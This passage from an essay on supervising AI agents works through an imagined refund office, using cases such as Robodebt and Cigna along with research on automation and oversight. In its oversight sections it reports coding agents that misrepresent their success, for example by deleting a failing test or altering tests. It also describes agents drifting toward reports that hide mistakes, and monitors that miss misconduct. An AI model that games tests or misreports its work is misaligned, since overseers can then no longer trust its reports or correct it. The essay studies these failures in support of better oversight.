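| Assigning work | Give out cases and pause an agent | Whether to run more than 40 agents |
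| Refunds over $200 | Check the evidence and return the case to the agent | Whether to pay |
| Agents' questions | Answer those that an existing rule or decided case covers | Questions that nothing covers, or on which two reviewers disagree |
| Rules and permissions | Suggest a change | Whether to adopt it, including any change to this mandate |
| Complaints about the AI supervisor | Nothing | What to do about the complaint |

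The limit on agents matters because an AI supervisor can start new ones in seconds. It could add a hundred before the human noticed, which would multiply the cases to audit even if every agent followed the rules.

Permissions should enforce as much of the mandate as possible. An agent that can't delete a customer's record should not be able to get it deleted by asking an AI supervisor with wider access. The simplest solution is to give the supervisor only the access to payments and records that it needs for checking. The supervisor can then recommend a $640 refund, but the money goes out only if the human approves.

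An AI supervisor's rules for escalating to the human should be as specific as the agents' stop conditions. The agents' thresholds can apply to the supervisor too, with some additions for its own role. For example, it should escalate a case when it overrules an agent that asked for a human, when the same question has come up three times without a rule to settle it, or when its instructions from the human conflict. It should attach the agent's original question, because the supervisor's summary may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the problem.

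Agents also need a way to reach the human without going through the AI supervisor. Otherwise, an AI supervisor that misjudges a problem can keep every report of it from reaching the human. The human could reserve this channel for complaints about the AI supervisor and urgent risks of serious harm, so that it doesn't fill up with ordinary questions.

A morning digest like Groth's should arrive even when nothing needs a decision, because otherwise the human can't tell a quiet day from a broken AI supervisor. It could list how many questions the agents asked, how many the AI supervisor settled and how many it passed to the human. Software could take these counts from the logs. If the share passed to the human falls from 10% to 5%, the human can audit some of the newly settled questions before adding agents. If no digest arrives, the agents should hold payments and other risky actions until the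 human responds.

The mandate should name the human who is responsible for the whole arrangement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current technical protocols can show that an agent was authorized to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper also describes an open legal question: whether the person responsible for an AI supervisor should be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for everything its group of agents does. If the law adopts strict liability, a human who delegated nearly every decision would still be liable for all of them.

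## What rules and audits leave out

In the refund office, a person decides at most 90 of the day's 1,200 cases, while rules, permissions, tests and AI supervisors settle the rest. Critics of bureaucracy have long argued that organizations that replace judgment in this way may lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, discretion in cases that no rule foresaw, quality that nobody measures, or a person who can answer for a particular decision. But psychologists have found since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict at least as well as experts.

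### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. A clerk who has handled refunds for ten years may sense that a complaint is false without being able to name the clue. If that clerk writes the rulebook, the agents get only the knowledge that the clerk can put into words.

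Other knowledge stays unwritten because nobody thought to record it. The clerk may know that one driver leaves parcels with a neighbour, so most "missing" parcels on that route turn up the next day. Agents without this information would refund them all.

James C. Scott, a political scientist, collected examples of such losses in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). From the late eighteenth century, German foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species, which made the timber easier to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that helped keep the soil fertile. Scott also described strikes in which employees "work to rule", doing exactly what the rules require. Paris taxi drivers have brought traffic to a halt by obeying the entire traffic code. Such strikes disrupt work because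 the rules leave out some of what the job requires, and an AI agent that has only the rules will miss the same things.

Polanyi's argument is weaker against AI models than against rulebooks, because models learn from examples. Software recognizes faces although nobody wrote down how people do it, and a model trained on enough complaints might learn the clerk's clue. But it could not learn about the driver from any amount of general training. The supervisor can recover some local knowledge by asking the clerk to decide 50 old cases and comparing the answers with the rulebook's. Wherever they differ, the clerk either made a mistake or knew something that belongs in the rules. The supervisor has to do this while somebody still handles cases, and repeat it when the routes and drivers change.

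### Cases the rule did not foresee

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have a lot of discretion because people's situations vary too much for instructions to cover them all. Lipsky argued that their decisions add up to the policy people experience. For example, the speed limit in practice is the highest speed that police tolerate.

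Suppose the refund office refuses any request that arrives more than 30 days after delivery. A customer asks for a refund on day 40 after spending five weeks in hospital. A clerk might pay anyway. An agent that follows the rule refuses and doesn't escalate the request, because escalation is for cases that no rule covers. An auditor who checks only whether the agent followed the rule will miss the mistake. If rules settle 1,080 of the day's cases and 1% of those deserve an exception, about 11 customers a day get the wrong answer with no error recorded.

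Discretion can also make decisions worse. Lipsky described how overworked officials ration their help, take shortcuts, and favour clients who seem likely to succeed. A clerk might make an exception for an ill customer who writes a moving letter but refuse one who is just as ill and writes only two lines, whereas the agent would at least treat them alike.

As with the photograph rule, the supervisor can state the purpose of the 30-day limit and have agents escalate cases where a refusal would not serve that purpose. If agents escalate 2% of all cases for this reason, the supervisor has 24 more to review, which takes 96 minutes of a six-hour day.

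### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not involve AI agents, applied one calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, including many whom it did not fit. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to 2010–11, and the government started it in 2015 as a budget measure. The commission made 57 recommendations.

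A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a longer period's income evenly across its fortnights. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody with steady earnings all year. But suppose, using invented figures, that a student earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then claimed benefits for the 13 fortnights of the second half and correctly reported no income. Averaging over 26 fortnights makes it appear that the student earned $1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $300 a fortnight, the student appears to have been overpaid by $350 a fortnight and is given a debt of $4,550, despite owing nothing. An expert witness to the commission explained on Austaxpolicy, an Australian blog, that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic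 year don't coincide.

Mortgage Business reported that the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That is around $4,000 each. In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, and apologized, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

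The scheme dropped a simple check of when each person had earned the money. In the preface to her report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" as a way to decide entitlement without other evidence. Scott's foresters made a similar mistake when they managed the forest by the figures they had.

The rule was the main cause of the false debts. A thousand extra officials applying the same formula would have raised the same debts, so a narrower span of control would have helped only if those officials could also ask for payslips and act on them. An audit that checked each debt against the formula would have found hardly any errors.

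The incentive to save money helps explain why the rule lasted. LSJ, an Australian law magazine, reported that the Department of Social Services raised concerns in January and February 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law, and that the commission found the proposal put to cabinet misleading. Tribunals struck down averaging in many individual cases. These rulings were something like audit results, from people who had examined the facts of each case, but the government did not act on them, and the scheme continued until 2019.

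### Quality that nobody measures

A rule can be correct and still draw attention away from what it leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens to paid workers. In the main version of their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given. A reward for one task therefore pulls attention from the others.

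Suppose a refund clerk divides the day between closing cases and taking care over them, for example by examining photographs and answering questions thoroughly. Each activity is worth $100 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The company can count closed cases but can't measure care. On a fixed wage, the clerk willingly works eight hours, split equally between the two activities as the company asked. With a bonus for each closed case, the clerk works ten hours, all on closing cases.

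| | Fixed wage | Bonus per case |
|---|---|---|
| Hours closing cases | 4 | 10 |
| Hours taking care | 4 | 0 |
| Value of closed cases | $200 | $316 |
| Value of care | $200 | $0 |
| Total value | $400 | $316 |

The value the company can measure rises by 58%, while the total falls by 21%, even before subtracting the bonus. A smaller bonus would not solve the problem, because a clerk who is indifferent between closing cases and taking care will drop care as long as only closing cases pays. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding another that competes with it for the worker's attention.

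Their leading example was the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the tested skills instead. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

AI agents don't earn bonuses, but selection can have the same effect on them. Suppose the supervisor tries two versions of the rulebook each month and keeps the one under which agents close more cases per hour. That version may be faster because its agents skip the photograph. After ten rounds, the office could have very quick agents that examine almost nothing, though nobody asked for that.

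Care and speed need not compete as much for an agent as for a clerk, because a supervisor can often buy the agent more computing time but can't add hours to the clerk's day. Software can also measure more of the work, such as how many customers write back within a week. Some of what matters will still go unmeasured, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies seem useful for that part.

One option is to group tasks by how easily the employer can measure them, and to reward only the workers whose tasks are easy to measure. An office could have some agents compare refunds with orders and judge them on accuracy. Other agents could answer upset customers, and the supervisor would read some of their letters without scoring how many they send.

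Another remedy is to restrict what else a worker may do. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to do personal business at work than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to sell. This suggests giving AI agents tighter permissions when their results are harder to measure. An agent whose output must pass a thorough test can have more freedom in how it works than one that advises customers.

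### Spans of control at four airlines

Supervisors are likely to depend more on performance measures when they have less time for each person. The management scholar Jody Hoffer Gittell saw this at airports in the 1990s, when many companies were removing supervisors to give employees more freedom. She expected airlines whose staff coordinated well to need fewer supervisors, but found the opposite. *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001) concluded that smaller spans improved performance by helping employees work together.

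In *The Southwest Airlines Way*, Gittell (2006) compared nine sites run by Southwest, American, Continental and United over 12 months. She measured "relational coordination" among 12 groups, from pilots to cabin cleaners. The term means frequent, timely communication aimed at solving problems, along with shared goals, shared knowledge and mutual respect. After adjusting for differences such as flight length, she found that sites with more relational coordination had shorter gate times, used less staff time per passenger, and had fewer complaints, lost bags and late arrivals. The regression coefficients ranged from −0.21 for gate time to −0.64 for complaints. These figures do not measure the relationship between span of control and performance.

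Gittell reports in *Engaging Co-Workers in Relational Leadership* that American Airlines had 33.8 airport workers per supervisor and Southwest had 8.7. Supervisors at American spent their limited time on performance figures and on "pinning the delay" on a group. One of them said, "We only have time to focus on the bad apples." At Southwest, supervisors loaded bags and covered breaks, and when a flight was late, they asked why. Southwest also recorded a "team delay" when several groups had contributed, because arguments over who was at fault had become too angry.

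The Zimbabwe Independent's *What is the optimum number of subordinates for a manager* gives a correlation of −0.75 between span and performance from the 2001 study. If that compares the nine sites, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to −0.94, so the relationship could be weak or very strong. Southwest also differed from its rivals in how it hired people, dealt with unions and avoided layoffs. The study is good evidence that narrow spans can go with high performance, but it can't show how much Southwest would have lost by doubling its spans and changing nothing else.

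Some of what Southwest's supervisors did would help with agents. A supervisor can coach agents through written corrections, and can work alongside them by handling a few refunds from start to finish to learn what the summaries leave out. But agents won't work harder out of respect for a boss who loads bags, and there is no reason to expect friendship or pride in the company to unite them.

The need for trust applies only partly to AI agents. A Southwest station manager said that if managers screamed at people, "we won't know why it was late." Agents may not fear being scolded, but a supervisor still needs to hear about mistakes, so a scoring system that penalizes an agent for reporting a problem would be unwise.

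Gittell also noted that narrow spans are more common where people's work is interdependent, partly because workers can't easily judge their own performance from the result. Her findings therefore have little bearing on 40 agents handling separate refunds. They are more relevant to a dozen agents building one product, where the supervisor has to work out which agent's mistake delayed the product.

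### A person who can answer for the decision

A clerk who refuses a refund can tell the customer why. When an AI agent refuses one, the human supervisor is responsible but may never have seen the case. Someone will be blamed for a serious mistake, possibly a person who had little chance of preventing it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes situations in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. Elish named the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

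One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and let water drain from the core. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

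Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make errors, as Elish acknowledges, but designers had given them a misleading control room, and managers had left a known fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks. Blaming only the operators drew attention away from those decisions.

An office could name one supervisor of 40 agents as responsible for every case, even though that person leaves most of the cases unread. Someone judging blame after a mistake should ask whether the supervisor could have known about it and had the time and authority to stop it. If not, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the number of agents. A supervisor who must answer for the agents should therefore be able to refuse more of them.

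Rules can also make decisions easier to answer for. A clerk may not remember why they refused a refund in March, but the office's logs can show which rule an AI agent applied, and the person who wrote the rule can defend or change it. However, if a customer objects that the rule didn't fit their case, someone with the power to make an exception has to read the objection.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

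At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors were formally responsible for decisions they had no time to make. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on Cigna's PXDX system, which checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on the company's list of acceptable diagnoses for a test or procedure. PXDX was not an AI agent. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

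Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, and one doctor signed 121,000 of the denials. The reviews took an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours, which is nearly 60 doctors working full time for those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PXDX was created to speed up payment for routine screenings. It disputed that doctors rejected claims without examining them but declined to give details. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so the system decided only whether Cigna would pay. Members who sued Cigna in 2023 argued that the system broke a California requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, as The Hospitalist reported.

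For many of these claims, PXDX replaced automatic payment rather than careful review by a doctor. A full review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. In 2014, for example, it was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system. Adding the test to the list was expected to produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Nobody considered these claims individually before or after the change, but the default went from paying to refusing.

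Patients lost the benefit of the doubt, and the doctor's signature became meaningless. Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had correctly found a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

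The incentive seems to have been the main cause. Every denial saved money, and monthly scorecards showed doctors how many cases they had cleared but, in ProPublica's account, not whether the denials were right. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem applied to the people doing the checking. The rule contributed because a list of diagnoses can't account for what is in a patient's file. The enormous span came from the same wish to save money. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, said that reviewing each denial would mean hiring many more doctors, which he called inefficient.

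Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, no one would look again at 285,000 of 300,000 denials. Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans had a different process, which required approval before treatment. Members appealed about one in five of those denials, and about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned, according to ProPublica's later report on a congressional inquiry. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that decisions are good, though the share of all denials that were wrong may be below 80%, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

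The refund office must also choose a default, on a smaller scale, for doubtful $15 claims that nobody has time to review. If it pays them, it bears the cost of any mistakes and can see the total and decide whether to spend more on checking, whereas refusing them puts the cost on customers, most of whom will never write again.

### When a formula does better than a person

None of this shows that people would have decided better. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did as well or better in nearly all of them.

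Later evidence supported him. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reviewed 136 studies on a wide range of predictions and found that the mechanical method was "almost invariably" equal or superior. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

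One reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person may be tired, rushed or swayed by an irrelevant detail. If two clerks each decide a type of case correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on only 68% of cases. For nearly a third of customers, the result depends on which clerk handles the case. People also give too much weight to some facts and too little to others, and without regular feedback they may never find out.

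Errors from a shared rule can also be easier to correct. Because the same averaging method produced so many Robodebt debts, the government could cancel them together once it accepted that the method was unlawful. If officials had made 400,000 decisions that were each wrong for a different reason, people would have had to challenge them one at a time.

These studies make a strong case for replacing judgment with formulas, but they don't support rules that nobody has checked against real cases. Most of the formulas in the studies were derived from past cases whose outcomes were known, while a rulebook is often somebody's guess about what works. Robodebt's averaging was mechanical, but comparing its results with a few hundred people's payslips would have shown how often it was wrong.

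The studies also compared ways of combining information already collected. A person may still be better at noticing what information is missing, such as a hospital stay that the refund form never asks about. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. A person should overrule it if the man has just broken his leg. Meehl and his colleagues later warned that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions.

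An AI agent that interprets "fair compensation" is using judgment, not applying a fixed formula. Earlier tests found that models sometimes give different answers to the same legal question, so handing a decision to an agent may replace one source of inconsistent judgment with another. The research supports having the agent look up a fixed calculation, but it provides little evidence about the agent's own judgment.

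For ordinary refunds, the office can test whether the rule or the supervisor decides better. The supervisor reviews 500 old cases for which later warehouse and carrier records show the right decision, without seeing the outcome or the rule's answer. Suppose the rule gets 480 right and the supervisor gets 465. They disagree on 45 cases, and the rule is right in 30 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the supervisor has fairly good reason to let the rule decide such cases.

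The 15 cases that only the supervisor got right are still worth studying. If most of them involve customers who bought a gift, agents can escalate gift purchases and apply the rule to the rest. No such test is possible for a new kind of fraud, which has no past cases, or for a research proposal whose value may take ten years to appear.

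## Keeping the supervisor's attention and skill, and testing them

Every estimate for the refund office so far assumes that the supervisor recognizes every error that comes up for review. But people who mostly watch automated work tend to lose the knowledge and alertness they need when it goes wrong, so someone has to test the supervisor as well as the agents.

### How watching weakens skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases and the least practice. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle an emergency like a beginner.

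Taking over also requires knowing what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who opens one escalated refund has not had that preparation. After months of seeing only exceptions, they may not know that a carrier has changed its labels, and so may mistake an ordinary case for a suspicious one. They also see an unrepresentative sample of the work, because about one flagged case in four is wrong, compared with one in fifty across the office.

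The first people to watch automated plants had learned the work by doing it, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would know as much. Later supervisors of AI agents could also know less than the first ones. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, while its hiring managers put more emphasis on judgment relative to technical expertise. If people acquire that judgment by doing junior work, a company that hires this way may have trouble finding good supervisors in ten years.

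Some of the best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

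Attention also suffers when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything become quicker to say that nothing is there.

In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed many targets in harder images, even when they could correct their answers. A four-minute review of a refund is very different from a glance at a picture, so the miss rates in these experiments won't carry over to refund reviews. But the supervisor's random audits should turn up an error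 only about once a month, and people doing that kind of work stop expecting to find one.

### The case that oversight harms the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that developers build agents for speed and accuracy, then tell users to check the work without giving them the means to do it well. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve confident reports that are easy to skim. If a developer counts those approvals as successes when training the next model, its reports will be even easier to skim and its mistakes harder to notice.

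Their paper is a position paper with no new experiment. Its evidence comes from decades of research on automation, studies of people using chatbots, and a few studies and personal accounts of coding agents. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task that has little in common with supervising 40 agents. A direct test would follow supervisors for months and compare the share of errors they caught at the beginning and at the end. Without such a test, the feedback loop is still a hypothesis, and although the loss of skill is plausible, nobody can say how large it is or how quickly it happens.

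Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This explains why adapting may be hard, but doesn't show that people will fail to.

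By one account, better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and no interface can prevent fatigue at the end of a long session. The test of ParallelPilot doesn't settle this, because although its users noticed waiting agents sooner, nobody measured whether they caught more mistakes.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents will hardly need oversight. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on ratings from tired people can't produce them. But the objection has some force even with imperfect agents. Suppose errors fall from 10% of cases to 1%, and the share that the supervisor misses rises from 16% to 30%, as in Wolfe's experiment. Missed errors still fall from 16 to 3 per 1,000 cases. Better agents can therefore make the office safer even though the supervisor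 catches a smaller share of their errors, unless the remaining errors are much more serious.

### Shortcuts that developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all but one of whom used agents several times a week. The developers set limits and worked out plans with the agents beforehand, and rarely watched them work. When discussing oversight, they talked most about reviewing the results, which they kept manageable with four shortcuts.

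| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as an account of what it did | The agent may have departed from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may be poor, or the agent may have changed them |
| Skim summaries, file names and explanations | A summary can omit a mistake, and explanations are sometimes confidently wrong |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer may not recognize a mistake |

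One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The code worked and every line "looked legit", but the developer admitted they were not a good judge of Go. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although models often make the same errors.

Some of these failures occur in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent reported converting a set of tests but had deleted one it could not get to work. A developer who looked only for failing tests would have missed the deletion.

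The developers had good reasons for their shortcuts. Each time an agent fixed a problem, it might have changed something elsewhere, so they felt they had to review all the code again. They also understood the code less well because they had not written it. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or a sensible way to cope, and eventually called them imperfect but necessary. One developer still read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

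The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers, partly because confidentiality agreements made people at other companies reluctant to take part. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so close monitoring may have seemed unnecessary. The interviews can show which shortcuts people use, but not how many mistakes each one lets through. They also aren't independent support for the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which relies on them and shares an author, Samir Passi, with the interview study.

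### Making practice part of the job

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or train on a simulator. The refund office could similarly require its supervisor to pick one refund a day at random, so that it is usually an ordinary case, and settle it from start to finish without an agent. The supervisor would also learn what customers now complain about and which rules are awkward to apply.

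The supervisor should also have a fixed time each day, with messages turned off, to read one case's full record. Otherwise, the supervisor will tend to spend that time answering agents' requests, because agents have to wait for those answers but not for the reading.

For some flagged cases, the software could hide the agent's decision until the supervisor has recorded their own. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Hiding some decisions also helps test whether the supervisor is doing this. Suppose the software chooses at random which decisions to hide, and the supervisor disagrees with 25% of the hidden decisions but only 10% of the visible ones. The difference suggests that seeing the agents' answers sways the supervisor. People may dislike such a system, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer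 systems that let them rely on AI too much.

Rotating tasks can reduce fatigue and maintain skill. A supervisor working alone can alternate between reviewing flagged cases, doing audits and processing refunds by hand. Two supervisors can swap roles each week and overlap for 15 to 30 minutes at each handover. The person who reviews the agents' work should have no target for the number of cases closed, since a target would reward approving them quickly.

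These procedures take time from other work. Suppose the supervisor processes one refund by hand each day, which takes 12 minutes, and reviews one planted error, which takes 4. The supervisor has 48 minutes left after the flagged cases, enough for nine ordinary audits and one full record. To find the extra 16 minutes, the supervisor could skip four of the ordinary audits, or the office could run 38 agents instead of 40, which would produce about four fewer flagged cases a day.

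### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they found them. This measures attention and may also improve it. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert in later periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

The refund office could test its human supervisor with old errors, as it might test an AI supervisor, but another person or a program would have to choose and insert them. The supervisor should know that the office plants errors but not which cases contain them.

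Suppose the office plants one error in the flagged queue each working day for a month, and the supervisor catches 14 of the 20. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. Of the day's 24 errors, the automatic check flags 19. A supervisor who catches 70% of those finds about 13, so 11 errors a day get through, compared with five if the supervisor caught every flagged error. Given the confidence interval, the supervisor could be catching anywhere from about 9 to 17 errors a day.

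This result also weakens the evidence from audits. If the supervisor notices only 70% of the errors in the cases they audit, 240 audits that find no errors put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.8% instead of 1.25%. Real errors are much rarer in the audits than in the flagged queue, so the supervisor may miss a larger share of them there.

Knowing which six errors the supervisor missed is more useful than knowing the percentage. Suppose the supervisor caught all 12 planted errors that were visible in the order details, but only two of the eight that were visible only in the customer's photograph. If the supervisor were equally good at catching both kinds, six misses would all be photograph errors less than once in 1,000 times. Telling the supervisor to concentrate harder would probably do little good. The office should display the photograph next to the order, so that nobody has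 to open a separate file, and then test the supervisor with new photograph errors.

If the supervisor caught 18 of 20 the next month, that would be encouraging but not conclusive. Even if the supervisor's ability had not changed, an improvement at least that large would occur about 12% of the time. The office should combine several months of results before it decides that the new display works or lets the supervisor take on more agents.

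### Measures of supervision

Planted errors are one of several possible measures of whether supervision is real. Each can make supervision look better or worse than it is.

| Measure | Possible warning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Reviews get shorter, or stay the same length as cases get harder | Experience also makes people faster, and an open window may belong to someone at lunch |
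| Rate of overrides | The supervisor rejects fewer of the agents' decisions | The agents may have improved |
| Planted errors caught | The supervisor misses many of them | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Time to halt an agent | Stopping an agent takes many minutes in a drill | In a drill, the supervisor already knows that something is wrong |
| Share of work examined | The share falls as the office adds agents | Opening a case may count as examining it |

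An average review time can hide poor reviews. A supervisor who approves 80 cases in one minute each and spends 28 minutes on each of ten others averages the planned 4 minutes. The office should count the reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the case.

The override rate is especially ambiguous. An attentive supervisor in the refund office rejects about 19 of 78 flagged decisions, or 24%. If the agents improve until only 0.5% of all cases are wrong, the rate falls to about 7%. It also falls to about 7% if the agents stay the same but approval fatigue makes the supervisor miss 70% of the errors. Planted errors can distinguish these two situations, because an attentive supervisor will still catch most of them.

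Most of the delay in halting an agent may come before anyone presses the stop button. The 40 agents close 200 cases an hour. If the supervisor needs two minutes to stop them all, they close about seven more cases, but if the supervisor takes three hours to notice a fault, they close 600. A useful drill would therefore start with a simulated fault and measure the time until the last agent stops.

The share of work a supervisor examines means little unless we also know how long the supervisor spent on it, as Cigna's 1.2-second reviews showed. How the supervisor chose the cases also matters, because reviewing 90 easy cases reveals less than reviewing 90 flagged or random ones.

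Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of a supervisor's attention are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer might later use them to judge performance. People also adjust to whatever their employer measures. A supervisor with a target for overrides can reject a few good decisions to meet it, and one with a minimum review time can leave each case open until the time is up. The office can reduce this temptation by using the results to change the workload or the display, not to set the supervisor's pay.

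### Anthropic's proposed measures

Anthropic proposed its own measures of oversight in September 2026, days after its chief executive called for leading AI companies to slow down together (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outside researchers had already asked whether human oversight could keep up as AI does more AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that tests of what models can do don't answer this question, and proposed other measures.

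Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research done by AI, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), its oversight measures are coverage (the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor), review latency (the delay before a review) and escalation rate.

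In August 2026, coverage was 100%, the system blocked 0.002% of actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most used platform alone. That is one human review a week for every 600 agents, so almost all of this oversight is automatic.

A monitor with full coverage looks at everything but can still miss misconduct. The refund office's automatic check, for example, covers all 1,200 cases and misses one error in five. Two blocked actions in 100,000 could mean that the agents behave very well or that the monitor misses most misconduct. To tell the difference, outsiders would need the share of known misbehaviour that the monitor detects and independent attempts to get past it, according to PyTorchKR. These tests work like planted errors, on a larger scale. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work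 inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams, which would make such tests possible.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those used in certain listed areas, such as deciding who gets into a school or training course. An office that uses AI to handle ordinary refunds would probably not be covered. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirement to December 2, 2027 for systems used in the listed areas, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

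Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Mitchell and colleagues note that, under the Act, overseers should also remain alert to automation bias.

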